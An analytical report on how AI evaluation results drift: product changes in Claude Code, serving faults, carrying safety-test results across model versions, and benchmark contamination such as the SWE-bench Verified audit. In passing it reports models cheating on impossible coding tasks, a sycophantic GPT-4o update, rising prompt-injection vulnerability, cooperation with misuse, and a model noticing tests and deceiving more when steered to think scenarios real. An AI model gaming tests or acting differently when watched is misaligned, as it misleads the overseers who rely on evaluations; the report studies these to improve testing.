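A product can also get worse while its model's weights stay the same. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits made the program look frozen. It reversed the decision on 7 April. On 26 March, it introduced a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

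The last change, on 16 April, added an instruction to the system prompt to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. When Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

None of these changes affected the API, the interface through which other software calls the model. Weekly runs of a coding benchmark through the API that spring would therefore have missed the problems that Claude Code users correctly reported.

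Differences in tool access can cause similar confusion. OpenAI corrected a SecureBio score for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2% because web search had been on for Astra and off for the models it was compared with, as Infobae also reports.

Routing is harder to notice, because another model answers under the same name. If 5% of requests go to a fallback model that scores ten points lower, the average drops by only half a point, which few tests could detect. But safeguards route requests by subject, so a security researcher might get the weaker model most of the time while a novelist never does, which makes the average misleading for both.

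A provider may also compress the weights, storing each number with fewer digits to save memory and money. This can change some answers, and customers can't see it directly. Outsiders can check for such differences when the developer has published the original weights. *Model Equality Testing* (Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had released, and found detectable differences in some of the services. Such a comparison can't by itself show whether compression or some other change caused the difference. For closed models, only the developer has the original weights to compare against.

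### Faults in serving the model

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail how faults in the company's infrastructure caused some customers to get worse answers between August and early September 2025.

From 5 August, Anthropic mistakenly sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The model was still Sonnet 4, but the answers were worse. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the mistake more frequent from 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up requests tended to go back to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others.

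Another fault made the model occasionally produce Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts. The remaining fault, a bug in the software that selects the most probable next tokens, sometimes returned completely wrong ones. This happened only with certain configurations and numbers of requests processed together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's evaluations did not catch the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The routing fault would have been hard to find anyway, because at a rate of 0.8%, only one or two questions in a 200-question benchmark would have gone to the wrong servers. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

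Misrouting also varied by service, peaking at 16% on Anthropic's own, 0.18% on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's. Testers who evaluated Sonnet 4 at the same time through different services could therefore have correctly reported different results.

### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Researchers were already arguing about changes of this kind in 2023. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks including mathematics, programming, sensitive questions and medical exams. According to tairc's summary, they found substantial differences and called for continuous monitoring. Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

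Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that the study had shown a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. In the programming task, the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the scoring method counted this as a failure because the code would not run with the marks included. In the mathematics task, the model had to say whether a number was prime, and every number in the original test was prime. The March version usually answered yes and the June version usually no. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that neither version was working out the answer.

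Their reply undermines the claim that GPT-4 had become less able, but there is still reason to monitor models. Software that ran GPT-4's code directly would have broken in June even if the model was as capable as before. Like any outside testers, Chen and colleagues could compare answers but couldn't see whether new weights, a safety policy or the infrastructure had caused the difference.

### A drift check, worked through

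Suppose a company tests a model on 200 prompts and it passes 160. Months later, the company tests a model with the same name on another 200 prompts of the same kind, and it passes 140. The pass rate has fallen from 80% to 70%, and the company wants to know whether chance could explain the drop.

If nothing has changed, the best estimate of the true pass rate is the pooled one, (160 + 140) ÷ 400 = 0.75. The standard error of the difference between two such samples is √(0.75 × 0.25 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.043. The observed difference is 0.10, so z = 0.10 ÷ 0.043 ≈ 2.3. An unchanged model would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 2% of the time.

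That is fair evidence of a change if the company checks only once. If it checks every week with fresh prompts, an unchanged model will produce a z of this size about once a year, so the company should run the check again before acting on a single alarm.

Companies usually reuse the same prompts, and then this calculation is the wrong one, because it treats the two sets of results as unrelated. A prompt that was easy in spring is probably still easy in autumn. A paired test looks only at the prompts whose outcome changed. If *b* prompts passed before and fail now, and *c* prompts failed before and pass now, then z = (*b* − *c*) ÷ √(*b* + *c*). Statisticians know this as McNemar's test. The same totals, 160 and then 140, can give quite different answers:

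| Passed before, fail now | Failed before, pass now | z |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 48 | 28 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 40 | 2.0 |

In the top row, the model lost 20 prompts and gained none, which is very hard to attribute to chance. In the bottom row, half the prompts switched, and much of the net loss could be noise. The row with 48 and 28 is what we would expect if the two rounds were independent, and it gives the same z as the unpaired calculation. Real results are usually more consistent than that, so pairing normally makes a real change easier to detect. Pairing also produces a list of the prompts the model lost, which is often more useful than the z.

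Two hundred prompts are too few to detect small changes. A drop of three percentage points, roughly the size of the one Anthropic traced to its system prompt, would lower the count from 160 to 154, which gives an unpaired z of only 0.7. An unpaired test at the usual 5% level needs about 2,900 prompts in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that small.

The scoring may also have changed, especially if another language model does the grading. A company that kept the old answers can check by grading them again with today's grader. If 160 of them passed in spring and only 145 pass now, most of the apparent drop came from the grader. tairc recommends keeping raw outputs, which makes this check possible.

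### What a pinned snapshot settles

Pinning means requesting a dated snapshot by its full name, so that the label can't move to a newer release. It rules out some causes of change, but not most of them.

| Change | Does pinning rule it out? |
|---|---|
| The label moves to a newer release | Yes |
| The developer trains the model further after a pre-release test | No, the snapshot on sale is already the later version |
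| The developer changes the system prompt or the default effort | Only if the customer sets both through the API |
| The developer changes filters or account rules | No |
| Another model answers some requests | No, unless the customer can turn routing off |
| The provider compresses the weights | Only if the provider promises not to |
| Servers malfunction | No |

Even a pinned model doesn't always give the same answer. Anthropic warns that identical requests can produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero, and OpenAI offers repeatable output only on a best-effort basis, as tairc notes. One bad answer after months of good ones may therefore not mean that the model has changed. If a summariser omitted an important caveat in 1 of 100 runs last month and omits it in 40 of 100 now, something has changed, but detecting that requires repeated runs on both occasions.

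Pinning a snapshot is still worth doing for anyone who depends on a test result, because it removes the largest source of change. Until the developer retires the snapshot, the most informative check is to run a fixed set of prompts through the finished product, using the same account and settings as staff. A test of the bare API would have missed all the Claude Code problems.

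## When can results be carried over to a new version?

Developers rarely repeat every test when they release a new version of a model. If they consider the change small, or the new model weaker than one they have already tested, they rely on the older results. They usually explain these decisions publicly in the system card, the document where they report the tests they ran before release.

### Three releases

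OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 covers two versions of the model. Outside experts red-teamed (deliberately tried to provoke dangerous behaviour from) a near-final checkpoint, and OpenAI tested the same checkpoint for catastrophic risk. OpenAI ran its standard safety tests, such as whether the model refuses forbidden requests, on the released version. It held that the checkpoint's results still applied to that version because the base model was the same and later training had only improved how the model followed instructions and output formats.

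Those improvements could affect risk. In a long task, a model has to issue many commands in the exact format its tools expect, so a model that makes fewer formatting mistakes may finish tasks that the checkpoint would have failed. The effect may well have been negligible, but only a rerun could have shown that.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, less than three months after Claude Opus 4. At the time, its policy required a comprehensive assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model that had one. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), Opus 4.1 did not meet that threshold, so "no further testing is necessary".

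Anthropic still repeated its automated tests on biology, cybersecurity and AI research, along with a shortened, English-only set of refusal tests and a simulated audit of the model's behaviour. It skipped expert red-teaming and uplift trials, in which people attempt a task with and without the model to see how much it helps them. It also skipped one of its two AI research test suites, the staff survey and new pre-release tests by government partners. Anthropic wrote that the government results for Opus 4 remained relevant.

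When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it compared the model with a stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview, which it had assessed in full the month before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 describes new automated tests for biological risk, new cybersecurity tests and a long assessment of the model's behaviour. Anthropic did not repeat the expert red-teaming, the uplift trials or the staff survey. It argued that because Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier, the conclusions about Mythos Preview's ability to automate AI research "carry over directly".

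### The argument as premises

The reasoning in these cases can be written out as follows:

1. The developer tested the earlier model adequately.
2. The earlier model's risk was acceptable.
3. The new model is no more capable in any respect that matters to the risk.
4. The new model behaves no worse.
5. The safeguards and the uses are the same.

Therefore, the new model's risk is acceptable too.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the claim about capability for o1 and Opus 4.1 by relying on each model's similarity to an earlier one. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic instead treated Mythos Preview's capabilities as an upper limit. This is a better argument about capability because the two models can differ a great deal as long as the new one is weaker. It doesn't help with behaviour, since a weaker model can be less honest or easier to manipulate than a stronger one. That is presumably why Anthropic retested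 Opus 4.8's behaviour much more thoroughly than its dangerous capabilities.

### Was the earlier test sound?

If an older result is wrong, carrying it over to a new version repeats the error. One of Anthropic's tests gives a model programming tasks that can't be completed and measures how often it cheats even though its instructions forbid cheating. In May 2025, Anthropic published a rate of 5% for Opus 4. When it reran the test for the Opus 4.1 release, Anthropic found an error and corrected the figure to 19%. Opus 4.1 cheated 18% of the time, almost the same rate, but compared with the published 5% it would have looked more than three times as prone to cheating. If Anthropic had carried over the old result instead of rerunning the test, it would have understated the rate for both models.

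The tests of Mythos Preview also had a flaw. In one of them, a model must design DNA fragments that get past the screening suppliers use to catch orders for dangerous viruses. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believes the automated grader wrongly penalised Mythos Preview for a reasonable approach. Anthropic does not use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it, but the upper limit for this skill remains unknown.

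### Was the earlier risk acceptable?

A developer that carries over a result also carries over a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, and the standard behind that judgement can later change. When Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview fell below its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, the threshold covered models able to "significantly help" well-supported groups make them. By the time Anthropic released Opus 4.8, the threshold covered models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

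Anthropic calls this a clarification of what it had always meant and believes that its earlier arguments work under either wording. That may be so, but the new wording seems harder to meet, because a model could plausibly give significant help without replacing a world-leading specialist. If it is harder to meet, a model that fell below the old threshold would also fall below the new one. Carrying a result over would be riskier if a developer lowered a threshold, because a model that did not cross the old one could still cross the new one.

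When a result is carried over, its uncertainty carries over too. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview would give limited help to groups that couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, but was unsure how much the model might speed up groups with existing expertise. It repeated both the conclusion and the doubt for Opus 4.8.

### Is the new model weaker in every relevant skill?

A model with a lower average score can still be stronger at some skills. Suppose a developer tests ten skills, and the new model scores 3 points lower on nine of them and 20 points higher on the tenth. Its average falls by 0.7 points ((20 − 27) ÷ 10). If the tenth skill is writing working exploits for software flaws, anyone who looks only at the average will see a slightly weaker model and miss the most important change.

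Opus 4.8 comes close to this pattern when compared with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7. It scored 155.5 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, against 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview. The 1.4-point gain over Opus 4.7 looks minor. Anthropic also asked the models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, with safeguards off. Opus 4.7 succeeded in 1.2% of 250 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, about seven times as often. Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8%, so Opus 4.8 stayed well below Anthropic's ceiling for this skill. But if Mythos Preview had not existed, the small gain on the index could have been used to present Opus 4.8 as an incremental update.

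The ceiling was less secure in biology. In a test with unpublished RNA sequences, models predict how well each sequence will work. Opus 4.8's predictions correlated with the true ranking at 0.786, compared with 0.768 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic argued that someone designing sequences would make only the most promising ones, so it added a measure restricted to each model's top 5%. On that measure, Opus 4.8 fell to −0.029, no better than guessing, while Mythos Preview scored 0.214.

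The argument makes sense, and the top of the list is probably what matters in a laboratory. But Anthropic had not reported this measure in earlier system cards, and introduced it where the usual measure went against its conclusion. A measure chosen before the results came in would be more convincing.

Requiring the new model to score no higher than the old one on any test is unworkable because scores vary by chance. If two equally capable models take ten independent tests, the new one will score higher on at least one of them 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.5^10). The developer therefore has to allow a margin, and a wide margin can hide a real gain. On a test of creative biology, Anthropic reported 0.48 ± 0.09 for Opus 4.1 and 0.47 ± 0.09 for Opus 4. Those results are compatible with no change, but also with a gain of ten percentage points. Failing to find an increase doesn't establish that there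 was none, which the argument for carrying over old results requires.

Most of these comparisons also rely on cheap automated tests, while the results that developers carry over come from expensive tests with people. The argument therefore assumes that if a new model doesn't beat the old one on the automated tests, it won't give people more help either. That assumption seems reasonable for models from the same family, but it is less safe when the new model is better at something the automated tests don't measure, such as explaining a laboratory procedure to a beginner.

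### Does the new model behave as well?

An update can make a model's behaviour worse while leaving its capability almost unchanged. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 is the clearest example, but Anthropic found smaller ones when it reran its tests. Opus 4.1 cheated on 12% of a set of programming tasks that tempt models to take shortcuts, up from 9% for Opus 4. On one set of training tasks, the cheating rate fell from 15% to 10%, and the average across all the tests was the same for both models. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.1 might be somewhat more likely to cheat in real use.

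Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 about faults in its own code, but more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file take control of the model. Anthropic found that its safeguards closed the gap in practice. The premise that the new version behaves no worse than the old one therefore held only when its safeguards were in place.

Even if two model versions score the same on a behavioural test, their scores may not be equally good evidence of how they behave in real use. Opus 4.8 said more often than earlier models that it might be in a test. When Anthropic steered the model towards treating the audit's situations as real, deception and cooperation with misuse rose modestly. Anthropic considers it unlikely that this undermines its overall conclusions, partly because it saw little concerning behaviour when its own staff used the model.

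Anthropic expected Opus 4.1 to behave much like Opus 4 because of how it had built the model, and on most measures it did. The clearest difference was that Opus 4.1 cooperated with flagrant misuse about 25% less often. Knowing how a model was made provides useful evidence about its behaviour, but a developer can misjudge which changes are harmless, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update.

### Who can use it, and with what safeguards?

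Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview but released Opus 4.8 to the general public. A weaker model that many more people can use can pose more risk than a stronger one available only to a few vetted organisations, so an upper bound on a model's capability doesn't also bound its risk.

Anthropic acknowledged this and analysed two further dangers of general access. Opus 4.8 might undermine research at other AI companies or distort decisions inside governments that rely on it. Anthropic thought both unlikely, mainly because the model showed no consistent inclination to do such things and because Anthropic's terms don't let other developers use Claude for this kind of work. It considered monitoring only a weak protection here, because it sees much less of what happens at other organisations than at its own. Its evidence that the model would behave the same way there came from what it called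 "a few very lightweight assessments".

Safeguards can also make a carried-over result too pessimistic. With Anthropic's cybersecurity filters on, neither Opus 4.7 nor Opus 4.8 made any progress on the Firefox task. The sevenfold rise in working exploits therefore matters mostly for people who get past the filters and professionals Anthropic has exempted from them.

### Many small steps

Small changes between releases can add up, leaving the newest model very different from any model that was fully assessed. This can happen when the developer compares each new model with the previous release instead of the last fully assessed one.

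In 2025, Anthropic counted a model as "notably more capable" if it reached four times the effective compute of the last comprehensively tested model, or if six months of improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. If each release raises it by half, the fourth release has about five times the effective compute of the tested model (1.5^4 ≈ 5.1), and a full assessment is due. But if the developer compares each release only with the one before, the ratio is always 1.5 and never reaches four. After ten releases, the model has about 58 times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model.

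Anthropic's earlier rule avoided this problem because it always compared a new model with the last comprehensively tested one. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is less clear. It requires a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. An analysis in a system card counts, even if it rests on automated tests alone. A slightly stronger model with a light analysis could therefore become the new point of comparison, and over several releases, large differences could build up from the last model that experts red-teamed.

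This hasn't happened with Opus 4.8, which is weaker than Mythos Preview. Regular reviews of all the company's models also make drift easier to notice.

### Rules on when to test again

Those regular reviews are Anthropic's Risk Reports, which it introduced in February 2026 and has promised to publish every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly released models, and some internal ones, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The policy also sets a 30-day deadline for analysing an internal model whose risks "significantly exceed" those of models already covered. Anthropic may group similar models if it justifies the grouping.

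The policy doesn't put a number on "significantly more capable", so Anthropic decides when a model qualifies. The old fourfold rule was less objective than it looked, because only Anthropic knew the effective compute of its models. A model could also gain a dangerous skill with a much smaller increase. Outsiders could check the six-month limit most easily, and the regular Risk Reports keep something like it. But the reports don't guarantee new tests with human participants, because the policy largely lets Anthropic choose the evaluations.

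OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made a similar change, replacing numerical thresholds for testing with descriptions in later versions of their frameworks. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute during training. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training.

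METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Version 2 of OpenAI's framework and Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's as in force that December. OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a danger threshold for which existing safeguards are not documented. It also covers an incremental update if the gain in capability is unexpectedly large. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model at its first external release, and a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Both rules are partly circular, because a developer has to do some testing to learn whether an update's capabilities have grown unexpectedly.

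The European Union has the most detailed rules. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it write a report on each model's risks. They must update the report when something materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable, such as further training, new tools, a serious incident, or evidence that the original tests were misleading. If the company itself makes the change, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the updated model in the EU. For its most capable models, the company must also update the report at least every six months, with exceptions for models that haven't changed.

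The Code sets out the carry-over argument as a formal exemption. A company can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it foresees no new ways for the model to cause harm, if it knows of no difference between the two that would raise the risk, and if the new model scores at most negligibly higher on any relevant benchmark. Because this last condition applies to each score, a fall in the average cannot hide a rise in one dangerous skill, provided that one of the benchmarks measures that skill. The company makes the comparison separately for each type of risk.

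If a new model qualifies, the company may skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise requires, according to a wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The reference model must already have been shown to comply with the Code. Companies also don't have to publish summaries of their reports on such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This second exemption is hard to justify, because outsiders need to see the comparison more when a company relies on an older model's results than they would after a full retest.

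California's Senate Bill 53 gives companies the most discretion. Large developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and each "substantially modified" version, but they explain in their own frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial.

### The cost of testing everything again

Automated tests can run in days, but uplift trials and red-teaming need qualified people, often for weeks. Anthropic's first policy required assessments every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one three days late because its teams wanted more time to get the best performance out of the model. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that the three-month deadlines had led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. A company that had to repeat every test for each release might well cut back its set of tests.

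Waiting for new tests also carries a safety risk. If Anthropic had delayed Opus 4.1 to run new human trials, people would have kept using Opus 4, which cooperated with flagrant misuse more often. OpenAI was likewise right to withdraw its GPT-4o update without waiting for a full assessment.

But a developer can find a regression only if it runs the relevant test. Anthropic found the increased cheating in Opus 4.1 and the weakness of Opus 4.8 to prompt injection because it reran the relevant tests on models it regarded as modest steps. Nobody knows whether a new uplift trial would have found a similar regression.

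Rerunning the automated tests on every new version, alongside the old model, seems worth the cost for any frontier developer. Doing so caught both regressions and exposed the error in the published figure for Opus 4. The case for repeating the human trials is strongest when the new model beats its supposed ceiling on a relevant test or when the developer opens access to many more people. Both were true of Opus 4.8. Anthropic had plausible explanations for the two biology results, but a small expert red-teaming exercise on those two skills would have tested those explanations for much less than the cost of a full assessment.

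## What does contamination do to an old score?

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It can make a benchmark that was sound for one model misleading for its successor, so rerunning an old benchmark on a new model gives a meaningful score only if the new model wasn't trained on the questions.

### How test questions reach the training data

The simplest form of contamination is a direct copy of test questions in the training data. Developers train models on huge collections of web pages and code, and anyone can download many of the best-known benchmarks. Copies can also enter during post-training. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3 and found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark,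 word for word in one of the post-training datasets. The Olmo team had been reporting ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error.

Answers also spread without the questions, because people post solutions, discuss them in forums and describe them in release notes. A model trained on a program's release notes may have learned how the programmers fixed a bug that later appears in a test.

Synthetic data can also cause contamination. Developers often use one model to write training examples for another, sometimes by rephrasing existing text. If that text includes a test question, the output may contain many versions of it, none with the original wording.

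Near-copies can also arise without copying. One exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The Olmo data contains a function that does this by a different method, probably because the exercise is a standard one. Spiesberger and colleagues call such an example a semantic duplicate, meaning that learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, even though the wording differs.

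Researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total, for duplicates of test questions. Software picked out the texts closest in meaning to each question, and a language model then judged which were real duplicates. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site.

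Developers filter their training data, usually by searching for long stretches of identical text. The filter for GPT-3, for example, looked for shared runs of 13 words. None of the published methods that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates or 0.3% of the MBPP ones. This test may be a little unfair to the methods, because the Olmo team had already filtered the data and probably removed the easy cases. Even so, a developer's claim to have removed test questions from its training data mostly applies to exact copies.

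### Why the order of dates matters

A benchmark score is safest from leakage when the model's training data ended before the benchmark came out. MBPP came out in 2021, so GPT-3, from 2020, can't have trained on its questions, but Olmo 3, from 2025, could have. If the two models had the same MBPP score, GPT-3's would be better evidence of programming ability.

Contamination often makes a new model's score on an old public benchmark less trustworthy than an old model's score, and the difference between them may overstate progress.

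| When the training data ended | Type of benchmark | Risk of leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Before the benchmark came out | Newly written questions | Lowest |
| Before the benchmark came out | Questions from older public material, such as past exams | Moderate, because the model may have read the source |
| After the benchmark came out | Public questions and answers | Highest |
| After the benchmark came out | Private questions or answers | Low, though near-copies and accidental leaks remain possible |

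The relevant date for contamination is the end of all training, because a developer's stated cut-off may cover only pretraining. The ZebraLogic copies, for example, were in post-training data.

Dates also protect less against near-copies. GPT-3 can't have seen MBPP, but it had probably read plenty of code that flattens lists.

### How much near-copies can raise a score

Spiesberger and colleagues tested this on MuSR, a benchmark of long stories, such as murder mysteries, that take several steps of reasoning to solve. They split its 250 questions in half and trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on near-copies of one half. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, including the one with no copies in the training data. On TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles, accuracy stayed at about 28%. The model seems to have become better at MuSR but not at solving mysteries,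 although TrueDetective is a weak check because 28% is so close to the 24% expected from guessing.

A second experiment tested a lower level of contamination. The researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with near-copies of MuSR questions, four for each question in one half of the benchmark. They then trained three small models on this mixture. On the half without copies, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the clean version got worse during training.

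Spiesberger and colleagues describe the dose as realistic, even conservative, but they estimated it from MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises that are probably among the most widely duplicated test questions. They found no natural near-copies of MuSR questions in the data they searched. The 10 to 11 points are better read as how much MuSR scores might rise if its questions were duplicated in training data as often as MBPP's.

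The effect also varies by benchmark. Near-copies barely helped on ZebraLogic, and one set lowered accuracy by almost nine points. On MBPP, they raised accuracy by 7 points on the half without copies, and from 55% to 67% on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark. Those gains look like real learning. All three models were far smaller than frontier models, so the size of the effect at the frontier is unknown.

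### Ways to detect it

A **date split** compares a model's accuracy on questions published before and after its training data cut-off. LiveCodeBench made this possible for programming in 2024 by collecting contest problems with their publication dates. Some models did noticeably worse on the later problems. Leakage of the earlier problems into training data is the likelier cause if each model's accuracy drops at its own cut-off, because harder contests should lower every model's accuracy at the same point.

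Each new model leaves fewer clean problems, so a date split needs a constant supply of new problems. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites LiveBench, which draws on recent sources for this reason. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, dropped LiveCodeBench from its main index in January 2026.

Testers can also write **new questions that match the old ones**. Scale AI did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems in the style of GSM8K. Some model families scored clearly lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets, so their scores didn't seem to depend on any exposure to GSM8K.

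Matching difficulty exactly is hard, and small question sets give noisy results. With 250 new questions and a score of around 70%, chance alone can move the result by nearly six points in either direction. A more serious weakness is that the comparison can miss contamination altogether. In the MuSR experiment, training raised the contaminated model's scores on both halves by 20 points, but the model did equally well on each, so comparing them would have shown no problem. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest also reporting a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance. A gain on one benchmark but not the other is a warning sign.

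**Memory probes** prompt the model to recite a question or its official answer. A long, exact recitation is strong evidence that the model saw the text in training, but a failed probe shows little, because a model can learn from a question without being able to quote it. Even a successful probe doesn't show that memorization changed the score, since the model might have solved the question anyway.

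**Holding back the answers**, or the whole test, is mainly a way to prevent contamination. It can also help detect contamination if the tester has comparable public questions and the model scores higher on those. But training data can still contain near-copies of private questions, and outsiders can't check the private questions for errors. To test a closed model, the tester must send the questions to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to train on them.

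### Correcting a contaminated score

Suppose a model scores 80% and a tester knows that it has memorised 30% of the questions. If it answers all of those correctly, they supply 30 of the 80 points. The other 50 points come from the remaining 70% of the questions, so its accuracy on those is 50 ÷ 70, or about 71%. In general:

accuracy on the rest = (*s* − *m* × *a*) ÷ (1 − *m*)

Here *s* is the overall score, *m* is the share of questions the model has memorised, and *a* is its accuracy on them. With the same 80% score and perfect recall, the model's accuracy on the remaining questions is 78% if it has memorised a tenth of the test and 60% if it has memorised half.

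The tester rarely knows *m*, because probes find only the questions a model can be made to recite. The model may also get some memorised questions wrong. If it gets 90% of them right, its accuracy on the rest is 76% instead of 71%.

Using 71% as the clean score for the whole benchmark requires two more assumptions. One is that the memorised questions are as hard as the others. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have near-copies, and if the memorised questions here are also easier, the clean score would be above 71%.

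The other assumption is that training on leaked questions didn't help the model answer the unleaked ones. If it raised accuracy on those by ten points, as in the MuSR experiments, the model would have scored only 61% on them without the leak. The formula can help estimate how much a suspected leak could matter, but the result needs a wide margin of error.

### The SWE-bench Verified audit

SWE-bench Verified had both leaked answers, which raise scores, and faulty tests, which lower them. Its tasks come from 12 public Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the code from before the repair, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. The original SWE-bench came out in 2023. OpenAI then had three software engineers review each of 1,699 of its problems, and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. The repairs were already public, so a model could have been trained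 on them even if its training data ended before the benchmark existed.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's investigation into whether the models or the benchmark caused the slowdown. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on each problem and selected the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers examined each one, and another team checked the faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

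In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct repairs over details the task never specified. The tests for one problem in Pylint, a tool that checks code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report doesn't mention that name, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the task description left out. One change to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

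That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them without prior knowledge of the benchmark, the highest score a model could get without that knowledge would be about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

OpenAI first noticed signs of leakage when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A Django expert might know that too, and it would be useful in ordinary work, but in this task it revealed part of the answer.

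OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for memorised text. For every problem, GPT-5 received the description, the official repair and the tests, and tried different prompts on each model over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much each model revealed. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

All three models reproduced material from at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote out the official fix to a Django login function from a short hint. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini reproduced details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's identifier.

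OpenAI gives examples but no rates, so it is unclear how many of the 500 problems each model could recite or how much leakage raised any score. As a rough guide, if GPT-5.2 solved all 31 nearly impossible tasks through leaked knowledge, they added 6.2 points to its score (31 ÷ 500), and leakage may have helped on other tasks too. That is about as large as the top score's whole six-month gain, so small differences between the leading models mean very little. Leakage seems unlikely to explain most of the much larger 41.7-point difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

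OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, because its probes had found fewer and milder leaks there. Frontier models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too.

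### A private index and a wider gap

Moving to private questions reduces leakage, but it often changes the difficulty too. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests, and announced that private datasets made up most of the index for the first time (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Five tests with private or held-out material now carry 60% of the weight.

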